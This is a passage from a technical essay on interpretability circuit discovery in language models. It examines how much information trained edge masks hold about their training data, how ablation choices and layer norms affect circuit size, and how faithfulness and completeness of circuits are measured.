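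At this sparsity a mask keeps roughly 1,090 edges and can hold about 6,840 bits. That is 34 bits per example for the smallest training set, which has 200 examples, and 0.07 for the largest, which has 96,000 different prompts. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Xu–Raginsky bound falls from 3.4 for the smallest set to 0.16 for the largest. The mask trained on the largest set therefore can't have memorised much about most of its examples. The mask trained on 200 examples had enough capacity to memorise them all, yet its divergence is within 0.05 of that mask's.

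This is the best evidence that Edge Pruning's masks don't rely heavily on memorised examples, but it covers only one task. The results also omit the divergence on the training prompts, so the generalisation gap is unknown. The small mask may have recorded details of its 200 training examples that did little harm on new ones.

The training and test prompts also come from the same 30 sentence templates, so a mask that depends on those templates would still pass the test. There is evidence that circuits do depend on templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, and the groups shared almost no edges. A mask trained on one set of templates may therefore faithfully describe how the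 model handles them but fail on a new phrasing.

### How the circuit changes with the sample

Researchers can also draw several training sets from the same distribution and check whether they get the same circuit from each. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured the overlap between circuits as the share of edges in either circuit that were in both. Instead of training a mask, they used attribution methods, which score the edges and keep the highest-scoring ones. These methods use no random seed, so any difference between the circuits comes from the data.

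One study compared an established scoring method, EAP-IG, with a new one that tracks more closely how each activation changes between two prompts. At the same number of edges, the circuits that the new method found from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while being about as faithful. Circuits that change less from sample to sample generally reveal less about the sample, although overlap is not a measure of mutual information. The result suggests that the choice of method can change how much a circuit depends on its data even when its size stays the same.

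Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the data 100 times for each task and found that circuits from attribution methods were highly unstable. They point out that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on the sample, and that selecting a circuit from these scores can amplify small differences. If two edges have true importances of 0.051 and 0.050 and the circuit can include only one of them, a slightly different sample may reverse their order.

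Such a swap adds information about the sample to the mask, but the mask hasn't memorised any prompt or answer, and the circuit works about as well with either edge. Much of a mask's mutual information with the sample could come from such swaps. They do little harm to the circuit's accuracy, but they matter when explaining why the circuit includes one edge and not another.

These results come from attribution methods, and trained masks may be more stable or less. To measure how much the training sample affects an Edge Pruning mask, researchers would have to vary the seed and the training set separately. If changing the sample alters the mask no more than changing the seed does, there is little evidence that the sample matters.

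### The missing test

Randomly assigning pronouns to names would allow a direct measurement of how much training data a mask records. With 150 names, if a mask's accuracy on its training prompts is a, averaged over many random assignments, then the mutual information between mask and assignment is at least 150 × (1 − H(a)) bits, where H is the binary entropy.

| Accuracy on random pronouns | Least information in the mask |
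|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 28 bits |
| 90% | 80 bits |
| 100% | 150 bits |

The test would need task error as its loss, since the random pronouns play no part in a loss that compares the circuit with the full model. Repeating it at several values of λ, and at several values of k, would reveal how much each kind of sparsity pressure limits memorising. (A nonsense task with a consistent rule tests something different, because a mask could learn the rule.)

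There seems to be no published test of this kind on circuit masks. The nearest experiment is in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), which trains only a single linear layer on top of a classifier's internal features to predict a random label for each training example. The layer reached high accuracy, although the features had been trained only for the real task. Features learned for one purpose can therefore contain enough detail to tell individual examples apart.

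A mask may not be able to exploit the same detail, though, because it can only keep or remove units, while a linear layer can give each feature any positive or negative weight. The more useful part of the experiment is its method, which compared accuracy on random labels with and without three common ways to reduce overfitting, including weight decay. Each one lowered that accuracy. Running the same comparison for L0 penalties would replace much of the indirect reasoning about them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and penalises the network during training when the extra layer predicts random labels confidently. It treats accuracy on random labels as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on average.

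### Information that flows through the circuit

Some circuit finders do penalise information directly, but they penalise the information that passes through the units. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping whatever helps to predict a target. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply it by adding noise to each unit's activation h:

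new activation = z × h + (1 − z) × noise.

The gate z is a learned number between 0 and 1, and the noise has the same mean and variance as the unit's activations. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the estimated information that the noisy activations keep about the original ones.

Take the attention head that writes 6 after a girl's name and 4 after a boy's. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1. The noise then has the following effect:

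| Gate z | Average for a girl's name | Average for a boy's name | Spread of the noise | Gender information that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 bits |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 bits |

With mean ablation and no noise, a gate fixed at 0.1 would output exactly 5.1 or 4.9, and later layers could still recover the full bit. A small gate value passes less information because of the noise.

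None of this limits the information in the choice of units. Training chooses the units once, and information then flows through the circuit on every prompt. A mask that keeps every unit lets everything through, but the choice of units holds zero bits because there is only one such mask. The 67-edge he/she circuit may need to pass only one bit per prompt, the gender of the name, but the choice of those 67 edges can hold 690 bits.

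Bian and colleagues form the final circuit by keeping the k units with the highest gate values. A choice of 45 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads can encode about 125 bits, the same as an L0-trained mask of that size. The noise penalty might still make the learned mask depend less on the sample, but Bian and colleagues don't test that.

They compare the two kinds of penalty on completing year ranges. For circuits with fewer than 20 heads, replacing the information penalty with the expected number of open gates gave similar results. With more heads, the information penalty did clearly better on both KL divergence and the probability of a valid year. Their comparison of noise with hard-concrete gates is harder to interpret, because they conclude that noise works better above about 45 heads but describe hard-concrete gates as having better probability scores there. ACDC beat their method on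 small circuits for this task.

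## What does the count of kept units leave out?

Counting bits from N and k assumes that training chooses only which units to keep. Most circuit finders also adjust other things, such as the strength of each gate, the values that replace removed units, or an output layer. These adjustments can hold information about the training data that a count of masks leaves out. They can also let a smaller circuit reach the same loss, which lowers k even though the model's mechanism is no simpler.

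### Gates that stop halfway

The count leaves out the information in each gate's exact value, which is a real number. A gate at 0.3 counts as one open gate, just like a gate at 1. If each gate in the 67-edge he/she circuit is set to one of 100 strengths, the strengths can hold up to 67 × log₂ 100, or about 445 bits, on top of the 690 bits in the choice of edges.

Rounding every gate to 0 or 1 removes those 445 bits from the finished circuit. Comparing the circuit's loss just before and just after rounding would show how much it depended on them, but papers on circuit masks rarely report both losses. Li and Janson (2024) report a related comparison in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They trained hard-concrete gates on the edges of GPT-2 Small for 10,000 batches, and many of the gate parameters were still near zero, where the noise-free gate is half open. They kept the edges with parameters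 above 0.5 and found that adding those between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance. With the usual constants, that range covers gate strengths from 0.22 to 0.65, so these edges seem to have contributed little. But this compares two ways of rounding, so the loss with unrounded gates is still unknown.

In uniform gradient sampling, each edge has a learned probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On most draws, the edge's gate is exactly 0 or 1. With probability θ(1 − θ), which is at most a quarter, the gate is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The edge gets a gradient from the model's loss only on these draws.

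The even spread matters because the average slope of the loss between strengths 0 and 1 equals the loss with the edge open minus the loss with it closed. In the earlier example, the loss is (z − 0.4)² and the unit works best at 40% strength. The average slope is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, so gradient descent closes the gate, which is the better of the two options if the gate must end at 0 or 1. The rule is exact when one gate at a time takes a partial value, and approximate when many do. Li and Janson suspect that hard-concrete gates work for a similar reason, because their partial values give a rough estimate of the effect of removing an edge. They find this more convincing than the original explanation based on L0.

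The step-function gates of Gao and colleagues never take partial values, but after training they fit a real-valued scale and shift to the circuit's outputs. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit 0.5 above the wrong one on every prompt, for a loss of 0.47. Multiplying the outputs by 4 raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets their target of 0.15 without adding nodes or changing any answer. A single scale can store very little about the training data, but it can greatly reduce the k needed to reach a target.

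They also rescaled two nodes by hand in a circuit that counts nested brackets, to compensate for nodes they had removed as redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, in which a model spreads several concepts over shared nodes. To check one removal, they replaced a later layer's output in one channel with a linear function of an earlier layer's output. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 nats per token, while setting the output to zero raised it by 0.004. The later layer looks mostly redundant in that channel, but the circuit's count of 7 nodes and 4 edges depends on the rescaling.

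### What enters through the removed units

Activations from altered prompts change with every prompt, so they can bring in information that the circuit never computed. In an example from Li and Janson, Alice and Bob find a bone, and Alice gives it to someone. The altered prompt replaces Alice with Charlie and Bob with David. In both prompts the person named first does the giving, so the second name is the answer, and removed edges can still carry that pattern into the circuit. In the task of completing year ranges, the altered prompt changes only the last two digits of the year, so the removed edges still carry the century.

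Gao and colleagues saw this effect in early experiments. One of their tasks is to remember whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the removed nodes still supply the name, and a circuit can leave out the part that copies it. Good scores were much easier to get this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying to read. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits.

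A mean is the same for every prompt, so if it is computed carefully, it carries no information about the current one. Li and Janson take a separate mean at each token position, but their prompts vary in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation, so they pool the late positions.

The texts used to compute the mean also matter. Gao and colleagues average over general training text, while Li and Janson average over prompts for the task. A mean over year-range prompts can still encode that two digits come next, which the circuit has to compute when the mean is taken over general text.

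### Zeros and means

In the February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in all but one of the comparisons, although it looks like the stricter method because a zero carries no information about the task or the prompt. With zero ablation, the pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The replication's author estimates that mean ablation would require about 100, and concedes that the larger circuits may have been more faithful.

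This is surprising, because replacing a single component's output with zeros usually does more damage than replacing it with its mean. Li and Janson tested both replacements on each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, one at a time, on a task that requires identifying who received an object. The average KL divergence from the full model was 0.058 with zeros and 0.041 with means.

The type of model may explain part of the difference. In the weight-sparse models, only about a quarter of the activations at each location are non-zero, so zero is a normal value for most nodes. Mask training also removes thousands of units together and can search for sets of removals whose effects cancel out. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that abnormal activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for units removed at random, but mask training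 favours the rare masks where abnormal activations help.

In the discussion of the replication, one researcher proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the units outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them. The circuit would then have to work whichever of these units were missing, so a mask couldn't rely on one exact cancellation. Another strict test replaces each removed unit's activation with one from a randomly chosen text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation, and say their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

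### Constants trained to help

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a removed component's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average divergence from the full model. They want to separate the effect of removing true information from the effect of inserting false information. Suppose one head is the model's only source of gender information. Without it, the best the model can do is give "he" and "she" equal probability, for a loss of 0.69. If the head's activation from a prompt about Evan replaces the one from a prompt about Sarah, the false information makes the model confidently predict "he", which raises the loss well above 0.69.

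A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can't give a lower loss than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from fixed ones, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson trained the constants that replace removed edges together with the mask. For circuits with 1,000 edges on the task of working out who received an object, the KL divergence with these constants was 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with values from altered prompts. They updated a constant only on draws where its gate was exactly 0, because otherwise training could fit the constant to complement a half-removed signal.

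Li and Janson use one constant per component, the same at every token position. In GPT-2 Small, this takes 64 numbers for each of the 144 heads and 768 for each of the 12 MLP layers and for the token input, up to 19,200 in total. The L0 penalty doesn't count any of them. Even at one bit per number, the constants could hold about three times the 6,440 bits needed to specify which 1,000 of 32,491 edges to keep. Li and Janson decided against a separate constant for every edge because it would take at least 2 million numbers and, they say, might increase the model's computational capacity.

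Replacing a component's output with a single trained constant can make a neuron detect something it didn't detect before, even though the constant carries no information about the prompt. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of two heads and fires only if the sum is above 10. The first head writes 6 after a girl's name and 4 after a boy's, and the second always writes 0, so the neuron never fires. If training removes the second head and replaces its output with 5, the sums become 11 and 9, and the neuron now detects girls' names. Li and Janson argue that such constants only reduce the computation available to the model, but they acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They doubt that models have many of these unused mechanisms.

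Constants were trained for random circuits of similar size to test whether constants could make any set of edges do the task. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

| Task | Random edges, means | Random edges, trained constants | Optimised edges, trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 4.53 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| Year ranges | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Constants clearly help random circuits on the first task, but nowhere near enough to perform it. (The constants were trained for only 200 batches, though a smaller test suggested that more training would change little for random circuits.) The result rules out constants performing the task on their own, but a mask and constants could still build something new together, since the random masks weren't trained. Training both on a model with scrambled weights would be a better test.

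*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, limits this freedom by fixing the constants before circuit discovery, so they can't adapt to the mask. It trains each constant for at most 1,000 steps, starting from the mean over the task's prompts. Every 50 steps it measures the loss on separate validation prompts, and it stops early if that loss hasn't improved for 150 steps. The mask can still adapt to the constants during discovery.

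### Layer norms amplify what is left

Before a component reads the residual stream, a layer norm rescales the stream to a standard size. If a mask removes most of what the components write, the stream shrinks, and the norm amplifies the remainder. Here is an example for the final norm, just before the model predicts a pronoun:

| | Signal for the right pronoun | Size of the stream | Signal after the norm |
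|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Circuit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |

The circuit has lost 90% of the signal, yet after normalization its signal is twice as strong as the full model's. The February 2026 replication found that pruning did shrink the residual stream after the last layer. Its author then ran the full model on each batch, saved the scales its normalization layers divide by, and used them in the pruned model. With these scales frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

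Freezing the scales had mixed effects on generalisation. The author trained masks on prompts with one male and one female name, then tested them on prompts with two names of the same gender. Freezing improved the results in the larger model and worsened them in the smaller one. The author tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, and suspects that lucky or unlucky settings may explain the difference.

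The mask, the model and the prompt together determine a layer norm's scale, so the scale doesn't add to the mask's capacity. But it changes how many nodes a circuit needs, and so what a small k means. Zero ablation probably makes this problem worse than mean ablation does, because replacing a unit's output with its mean preserves the constant part of that output and so keeps the stream closer to its normal size. That may be one reason zero ablation gave such small circuits in the replication.

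Frozen scales also leak information, because they come from the full model's run on the same prompt. If the stream is larger after girls' names, the scale carries information about gender. Using one average scale for all prompts would prevent this, but the circuit would match the full model somewhat less accurately.

### Output layers trained with the mask

Cao and colleagues train a new output layer together with the mask, because BERT has no built-in way to label parts of speech. The layer turns 768 numbers per word into a score for each tag. With the 17 tags of the Universal Dependencies scheme, it has about 13,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues measure complexity as one bit per gate, which leaves these parameters out.

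In the reported results, the mask reaches high accuracy with 72 gates, or 72 bits, while the accuracy of a standard classifier falls sharply at around 20,000 bits. That makes the mask look about 280 times simpler. Both methods use the same kind of output layer, and neither total includes its parameters. This omission doesn't change which method is simpler, but it exaggerates the gap. Adding one bit for each of the layer's 13,000 parameters to both totals reduces the ratio to about 2.5.

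Their tests on reset models also suggest that the output layer matters. The masked model was 93.4% accurate at tagging parts of speech. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when they reset BERT's internal weights but kept its word vectors, and to 71.5% when they reset the word vectors too. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so an output layer can learn much of the task from word vectors alone. Training the output layer on the reset model with every gate open would show how much it can do without a mask.

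Circuits for next-word prediction avoid the problem by using the model's own output layer, but the loss can still make the task easier. On two of its three tasks, the replication's loss compared only the two candidate answers, such as "him" and "her". A circuit could do well on these tasks without making either word more likely than the rest of the vocabulary.

### Picking the best run

Researchers often train many masks and report the best one. Naming one of R finished masks takes log₂ R bits, so choosing a mask by its score on a set of fresh prompts can reveal at most log₂ R bits about those prompts. The 256 pruning runs of Gao and colleagues would allow 8 bits, far fewer than the thousands that many masks can hold.

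These bits don't increase the final mask's capacity, which depends only on N and k, but selection can fill more of that capacity with information about the data. In the earlier case, the training set leaves two possible masks and the random seed picks one. If researchers run both seeds and keep the mask with the lower loss, the choice can reveal one more bit about the prompts they used to compare the masks.

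Choosing among masks can bias accuracy on a small test set, even when the choice carries only 8 bits. If researchers choose the best of 256 masks by its accuracy on 150 held-out prompts, that accuracy can overstate performance on new prompts by up to 14 percentage points on average, according to Xu and Raginsky's bound. A second held-out set would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen mask's accuracy.

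The limit of log₂ R also assumes that all the masks exist before anyone scores one. Gao and colleagues' search ran eight jobs at a time for 32 rounds and used the results so far to propose new settings. Later masks therefore depended on earlier scores, and the search as a whole could absorb more than 8 bits.

Selection can change k greatly even when it takes few bits. Choosing between zeros and means takes one bit, but in the replication it changed the size of the pronoun circuit about tenfold. Gao and colleagues' results also improved greatly over the rounds of their search, so comparing circuit sizes fairly requires tuning each method the same amount.

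| Freedom | Does L0 count it? | Discrete or real-valued | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate gate values | As one open unit, whatever the value | Real-valued | Round the gates and report the loss before and after |
| Rescaled nodes or outputs | No | Real-valued | Report k without rescaling as well |
| Altered-prompt activations | No | Real-valued, different for each prompt | Use means or activations from random texts |
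| Means | No | Real-valued, but not trained | Average over general text |
| Removals that cancel out | No | Discrete, part of the mask | Remove random subsets of the units outside the circuit |
| Trained constants | No | Real-valued | Use one per component and fix it before training the mask |
| Layer-norm scales | No | Real-valued, but not trained | Freeze the scales, ideally at an average |
| Trained output layer | No | Real-valued | Use the model's own, or count the parameters |
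| Choice among R runs | No | Discrete, log₂ R bits for a fixed set of runs | Test the chosen mask on fresh prompts and report every run |

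## What does a curve of faithfulness against size show?

Each trained mask gives a circuit of one size, so researchers compare methods by plotting how faithful their circuits are at many sizes. If one method's divergence from the model is lower at every size, it also needs fewer units to match the model equally well. Its masks don't necessarily hold less information, because that also depends on how many units training could choose from. A circuit can also score well while missing part of the mechanism.

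### Making the curve

Drawing the curve for a trained mask takes four steps:

1. Train a separate mask for each of several target sparsities.
2. Round every gate to 0 or 1 and record how many units remain.
3. Delete disconnected parts, such as an edge into a head whose outgoing edges are all closed.
4. Score each circuit on held-out prompts and plot the score against the size.

ACDC produces each point on the curve by running its search with a different threshold. Edge attribution patching keeps more or fewer of its top-scoring edges, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Each trained mask comes from a separate training run, so two masks of similar size can differ in many edges, and neither is necessarily the best of its size.

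The third step matters because the training loss doesn't depend on whether the kept parts connect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), who introduced DiscoGP in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, delete every part that has no path from the input or no path to the output. A part with no path to the output has no effect on it, so deleting that part only corrects the count of parts. But under zero or mean ablation, a part with no path from the input can still add a constant. The pronoun circuit in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* has MLP nodes like this, and deleting them could change its output.

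### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small

Bhaskar and colleagues drew curves for Edge Pruning, ACDC and edge attribution patching on four tasks, using KL divergence from the full model.

| Task | Training prompts | Test prompts | Edge Pruning against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object, 1 template | 50 | 50 | Similar at low sparsity, slightly better at high |
| Who received the object, 30 templates | 200 | 36,084 | Much more faithful, especially at high sparsity |
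| Year ranges | 150 | 12,240 | Much more faithful, especially at high sparsity |
| He/she | 150 | 378 | Similar at low sparsity, slightly better at high |

The Edge Pruning paper attributes the small gap on the one-template task, as on he/she, to the task's simplicity. With 30 templates, ACDC's divergence at high sparsity is worse than 0.69, the value the paper gives for picking one of the two names at random. On the same task, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 98.8% of the edges removed that is as faithful and performs as well as ACDC's circuit with 96.8% removed, with 2.65 times fewer edges.

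They also plot performance, measured by the logit difference for three tasks and, for year ranges, by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. Edge Pruning does better on all four tasks. Higher is better on these plots, but a circuit that outscores the full model is not reproducing its behaviour.

The comparison leaves out other mask-training methods, because Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. Those methods gate heads or nodes, while Edge Pruning gates edges. The curves therefore show that training a mask over edges works well, but not how much of the improvement comes from the L0 penalty.

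### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues repeated their search for the smallest circuit over a range of target losses in two models that predict Python code about equally well, one weight-sparse and one dense. At any given loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged across tasks. They pruned both models with the same procedure, so this curve compares models, whereas the Edge Pruning curves compare methods on one model.

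Size here means the number of edges, which are non-zero weights between two nodes, but the gates turn nodes on or off. Suppose a mask keeps 40 channels of the residual stream and 40 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, every neuron reads every channel, which makes 1,600 edges. If each neuron in a weight-sparse model reads only four of the kept channels, there are 160 edges. Both masks keep 80 nodes, so they have the same capacity if the two models have the same number of nodes. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from the model's weights, which were fixed before mask training began.

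The February 2026 replication counts nodes instead of edges. Its weight-sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the weight-sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. So the advantage of weight-sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies by task.

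### One score for the whole curve

*MIB* reduces faithfulness across circuit sizes to a single number, the area under the curve. Researchers submit either several circuits or an importance score for each component. In the benchmark's original tests, attribution methods and trained masks beat the other approaches.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Two approaches worked particularly well: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable. Such components can make a circuit depend on the sample of prompts, so filtering them out may also reduce how much information the circuit contains about its training data. The competition scored faithfulness and did not measure this information.

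A single area under the curve can hide the sizes at which two methods differ. On a linear axis from no edges to all of them, circuits that keep 3% or less take up only 3% of the width, so a method could be best at the sizes people can read and still get a lower total score.

### From edges to bits

Applying the capacity formula to the two circuits from the 30-template task narrows the gap between them. The last column shows what the same edge counts would mean in CodeLlama-13B.

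| | Edges kept | Capacity in GPT-2 Small, bits | Capacity in CodeLlama-13B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,020 | 6,510 | 13,590 |
| Edge Pruning | 385 | 3,000 | 5,670 |
| Ratio | 2.65 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

For one model and one kind of unit, the conversion preserves the order of the methods as long as every circuit keeps less than half the units. It only compresses the distances between them.

Ordering circuits by edge count can give a different result from ordering them by capacity when N, the number of edges available to the mask, differs between models. A mask of 385 edges in GPT-2 Small has about the same capacity as one of 190 edges in CodeLlama-13B. A CodeLlama circuit with 250 edges would therefore have fewer edges than the GPT-2 circuit but could hold more information. The same caution applies when comparing a narrow dense model with a wide sparse one.

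Changing the type of unit has a much larger effect. DiscoGP can train one mask over edges and another over individual weights, and use both in the same circuit. The next table gives Yu and colleagues' results on identifying who received an object. The capacities are calculated from GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges and 85 million weights outside its embeddings.

| Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy | Capacity of the edge mask, bits | Capacity of the weight mask, bits |
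|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 100% | 6,170 | 0 |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100% | 4,570 | 11 million |
| Weight mask only | 100% | 1.87% | 98.4% | 0 | 11 million |

Adding the weight mask makes the circuit's total capacity about 1,800 times larger, but on a plot of accuracy against edges it looks like an improvement, because the circuit has a third fewer edges and the same accuracy. Yu and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of edges and, separately, the number of nodes, and neither measure includes the choice of weights. On these plots, DiscoGP's accuracy stays nearly perfect until about 1% of edges or 15% of nodes remain.

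### Redundant routes

If two heads pass a name's gender to the same neuron and either head is enough, the L0 penalty favours keeping only one of the two edges, as happened with the trained mask in the toy transformer of Conmy and colleagues. The resulting circuit is sufficient but incomplete, yet it looks better on the curve than the complete circuit.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which a component can depend on its inputs:

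- At an AND gate, the component has an effect only if all its inputs are intact.
- At an OR gate, one intact input is enough.
- At an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution, so losing any of them weakens the effect.

They illustrate the consequences with a toy circuit of six edges. Two edges enter an AND gate, two enter an OR gate, and one edge from each gate enters an ADDER. Dropping either edge into the OR gate doesn't change the output, so the smallest faithful circuit has five edges. There are two such circuits, and the random seed, not the training data or the model, determines which one the mask selects. That choice accounts for one bit of the mask. With twenty separate OR gates of this kind, the seed would determine 20 bits.

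To see whether real edges behave this way, they removed one or two edges at a time from GPT-2 Small. Removing one edge of an OR gate changed the KL divergence little. Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while at an ADDER gate the second removal added substantially to the damage. They classified edges by comparing circuits from two kinds of intervention, so a mismatch in the circuits' sizes can put an edge in the wrong category. The three types also leave out other relationships, such as a component that responds when exactly one of two inputs is active.

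### Testing a circuit in both directions

Ordinary mask training with altered prompts tests a circuit in one direction. The circuit processes a prompt about Sarah while the removed edges carry activations from a prompt about Evan, and the output should still be "she". Chen and colleagues add the reverse test, in which the circuit processes the Evan prompt, the removed edges carry activations from the Sarah prompt, and the output should be "he".

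Take a circuit that keeps only one of the two redundant edges into the neuron:

| Edges kept | Circuit has Sarah, removed edges have Evan | Circuit has Evan, removed edges have Sarah |
|---|---|---|
| One | "She", as required | "She", because the removed edge still reports a girl's name |
| Both | "She", as required | "He", as required |

(The neuron here detects girls' names and fires if either head reports one.)

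The reverse test alone has the opposite weakness, since it can miss part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore train on the sum of the two divergences. They tried this with ACDC, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning on three tasks, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The circuits were about as faithful as those of the same size from ordinary training, but deleting them from the full model did more damage. A standard faithfulness curve would show almost no difference between the two kinds of circuit.

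The combined loss also made circuits depend less on the seed. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For Edge Pruning with 1,000 edges, the combined loss reduced the average disagreement by 90 to 108 edges, depending on the task. For ACDC, the reduction was 20 to 24 edges.

These reductions suggest that incomplete OR gates explain only some of the arbitrary choices in a mask. Two 1,000-edge masks that share 60% of the edges either one keeps, which is typical of the repeated runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, disagree on 500 edges. A reduction of 100 would be a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different settings.

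### Making the rest of the model fail

DiscoGP, which came out before the analysis of logic gates, addresses completeness by training on the circuit's complement, meaning the full model with the circuit deleted. Besides a penalty on the mask's size, its loss has two terms:

- The faithfulness term is low when the circuit gives high probability to the full model's own prediction.
- The completeness term is low when the complement gives every possible answer equal probability.

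Suppose a model has two separate routes for gender, each running from the name to the output. If the circuit contains only one, the complement contains the other and gives the right pronoun a probability of, say, 95%. The completeness term is then 1.52. If the circuit contains both routes, the complement gives each pronoun a probability of 50%, and the term falls to 0.69, its minimum for two answers. If the completeness term has a weight of 1, adding the second route to the circuit lowers the total loss unless its edges add more than 0.83 to the sparsity penalty.

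Yu and colleagues tested the circuits and their complements on three tasks. A complete circuit should leave a complement that can't do the task.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Complement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
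| Who received the object | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| | DiscoGP, edges only | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.34% |
| | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.31% |

DiscoGP's circuits are clearly more accurate than ACDC's here, but the test used zero ablation, whereas ACDC had found its circuits by substituting activations from other prompts. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because substituted activations can be very close to the originals. On the object task, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. High similarity doesn't prove that the substituted activations still contain the answer. If most of an activation is constant across prompts, the part that identifies the name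 can change completely without lowering the similarity much.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. On the object task, deleting ACDC's circuit leaves the model at chance, but the circuit is also at chance by itself. The model's failure without the circuit therefore doesn't show that ACDC found the mechanism, since deleting any edge that every route depends on would have the same effect. On the agreement task, the complement (the model without the circuit) scores 21%, where guessing between the correct and incorrect word would give 50%. A score that far below chance means the complement still contains information about the right answer, although the completeness term is supposed to push its output towards an even split.

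The toy circuit with six edges shows another gap in this test. Deleting the smallest faithful circuit, which has five edges, leaves only the spare edge into the OR gate. That edge can no longer affect the output, because the gate's outgoing edge was deleted with the circuit. The complement therefore fails even though the circuit is incomplete. Training the complement to fail can catch a whole spare route but not a spare edge into a component that the circuit already uses, while Chen and colleagues' reverse test catches both.

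Chen and colleagues group DiscoGP with mask methods that recover only part of each OR gate. They object to completeness terms in general because search methods such as ACDC can't optimise them by gradient descent, and because the resulting circuit doesn't show which edges belong to which type of gate. Only the second objection applies to a trained mask.

Yu and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues (2022) with a stricter definition of completeness, under which deleting any subset of the circuit's parts should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. In the toy example, the circuit keeps only one edge into the OR gate, so deleting that edge disables the gate in the circuit but not in the model. A circuit with 1,000 edges has 2^1000 subsets, which is too many to test, and both groups consider random samples of them unreliable.

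### Higher accuracy than the full model

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, which turn recordings of speech into vectors. A small classification layer on top predicts, for example, which of 15 vowels a speaker said. These are the vowel results for Wav2Vec 2.0:

| Setup | Weights kept | Edges kept | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
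|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, trained classification layer | 100% | 100% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Mask, trained classification layer | 3.1% | 0.6% | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Mask, random classification layer | 2.4% | 2.7% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Mask, random model and classification layer | 3.8% | 0.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

The circuit with the trained layer is 30 points more accurate than the full model, so on at least 30% of the test recordings it is right and the full model is wrong. This would count as a success on a curve of accuracy against size, but as a failure on a curve of divergence from the full model. The paper suggests that the trained gates give the model some capacity to adapt, much as fine-tuning does, and that the mask may also remove weights that add noise.

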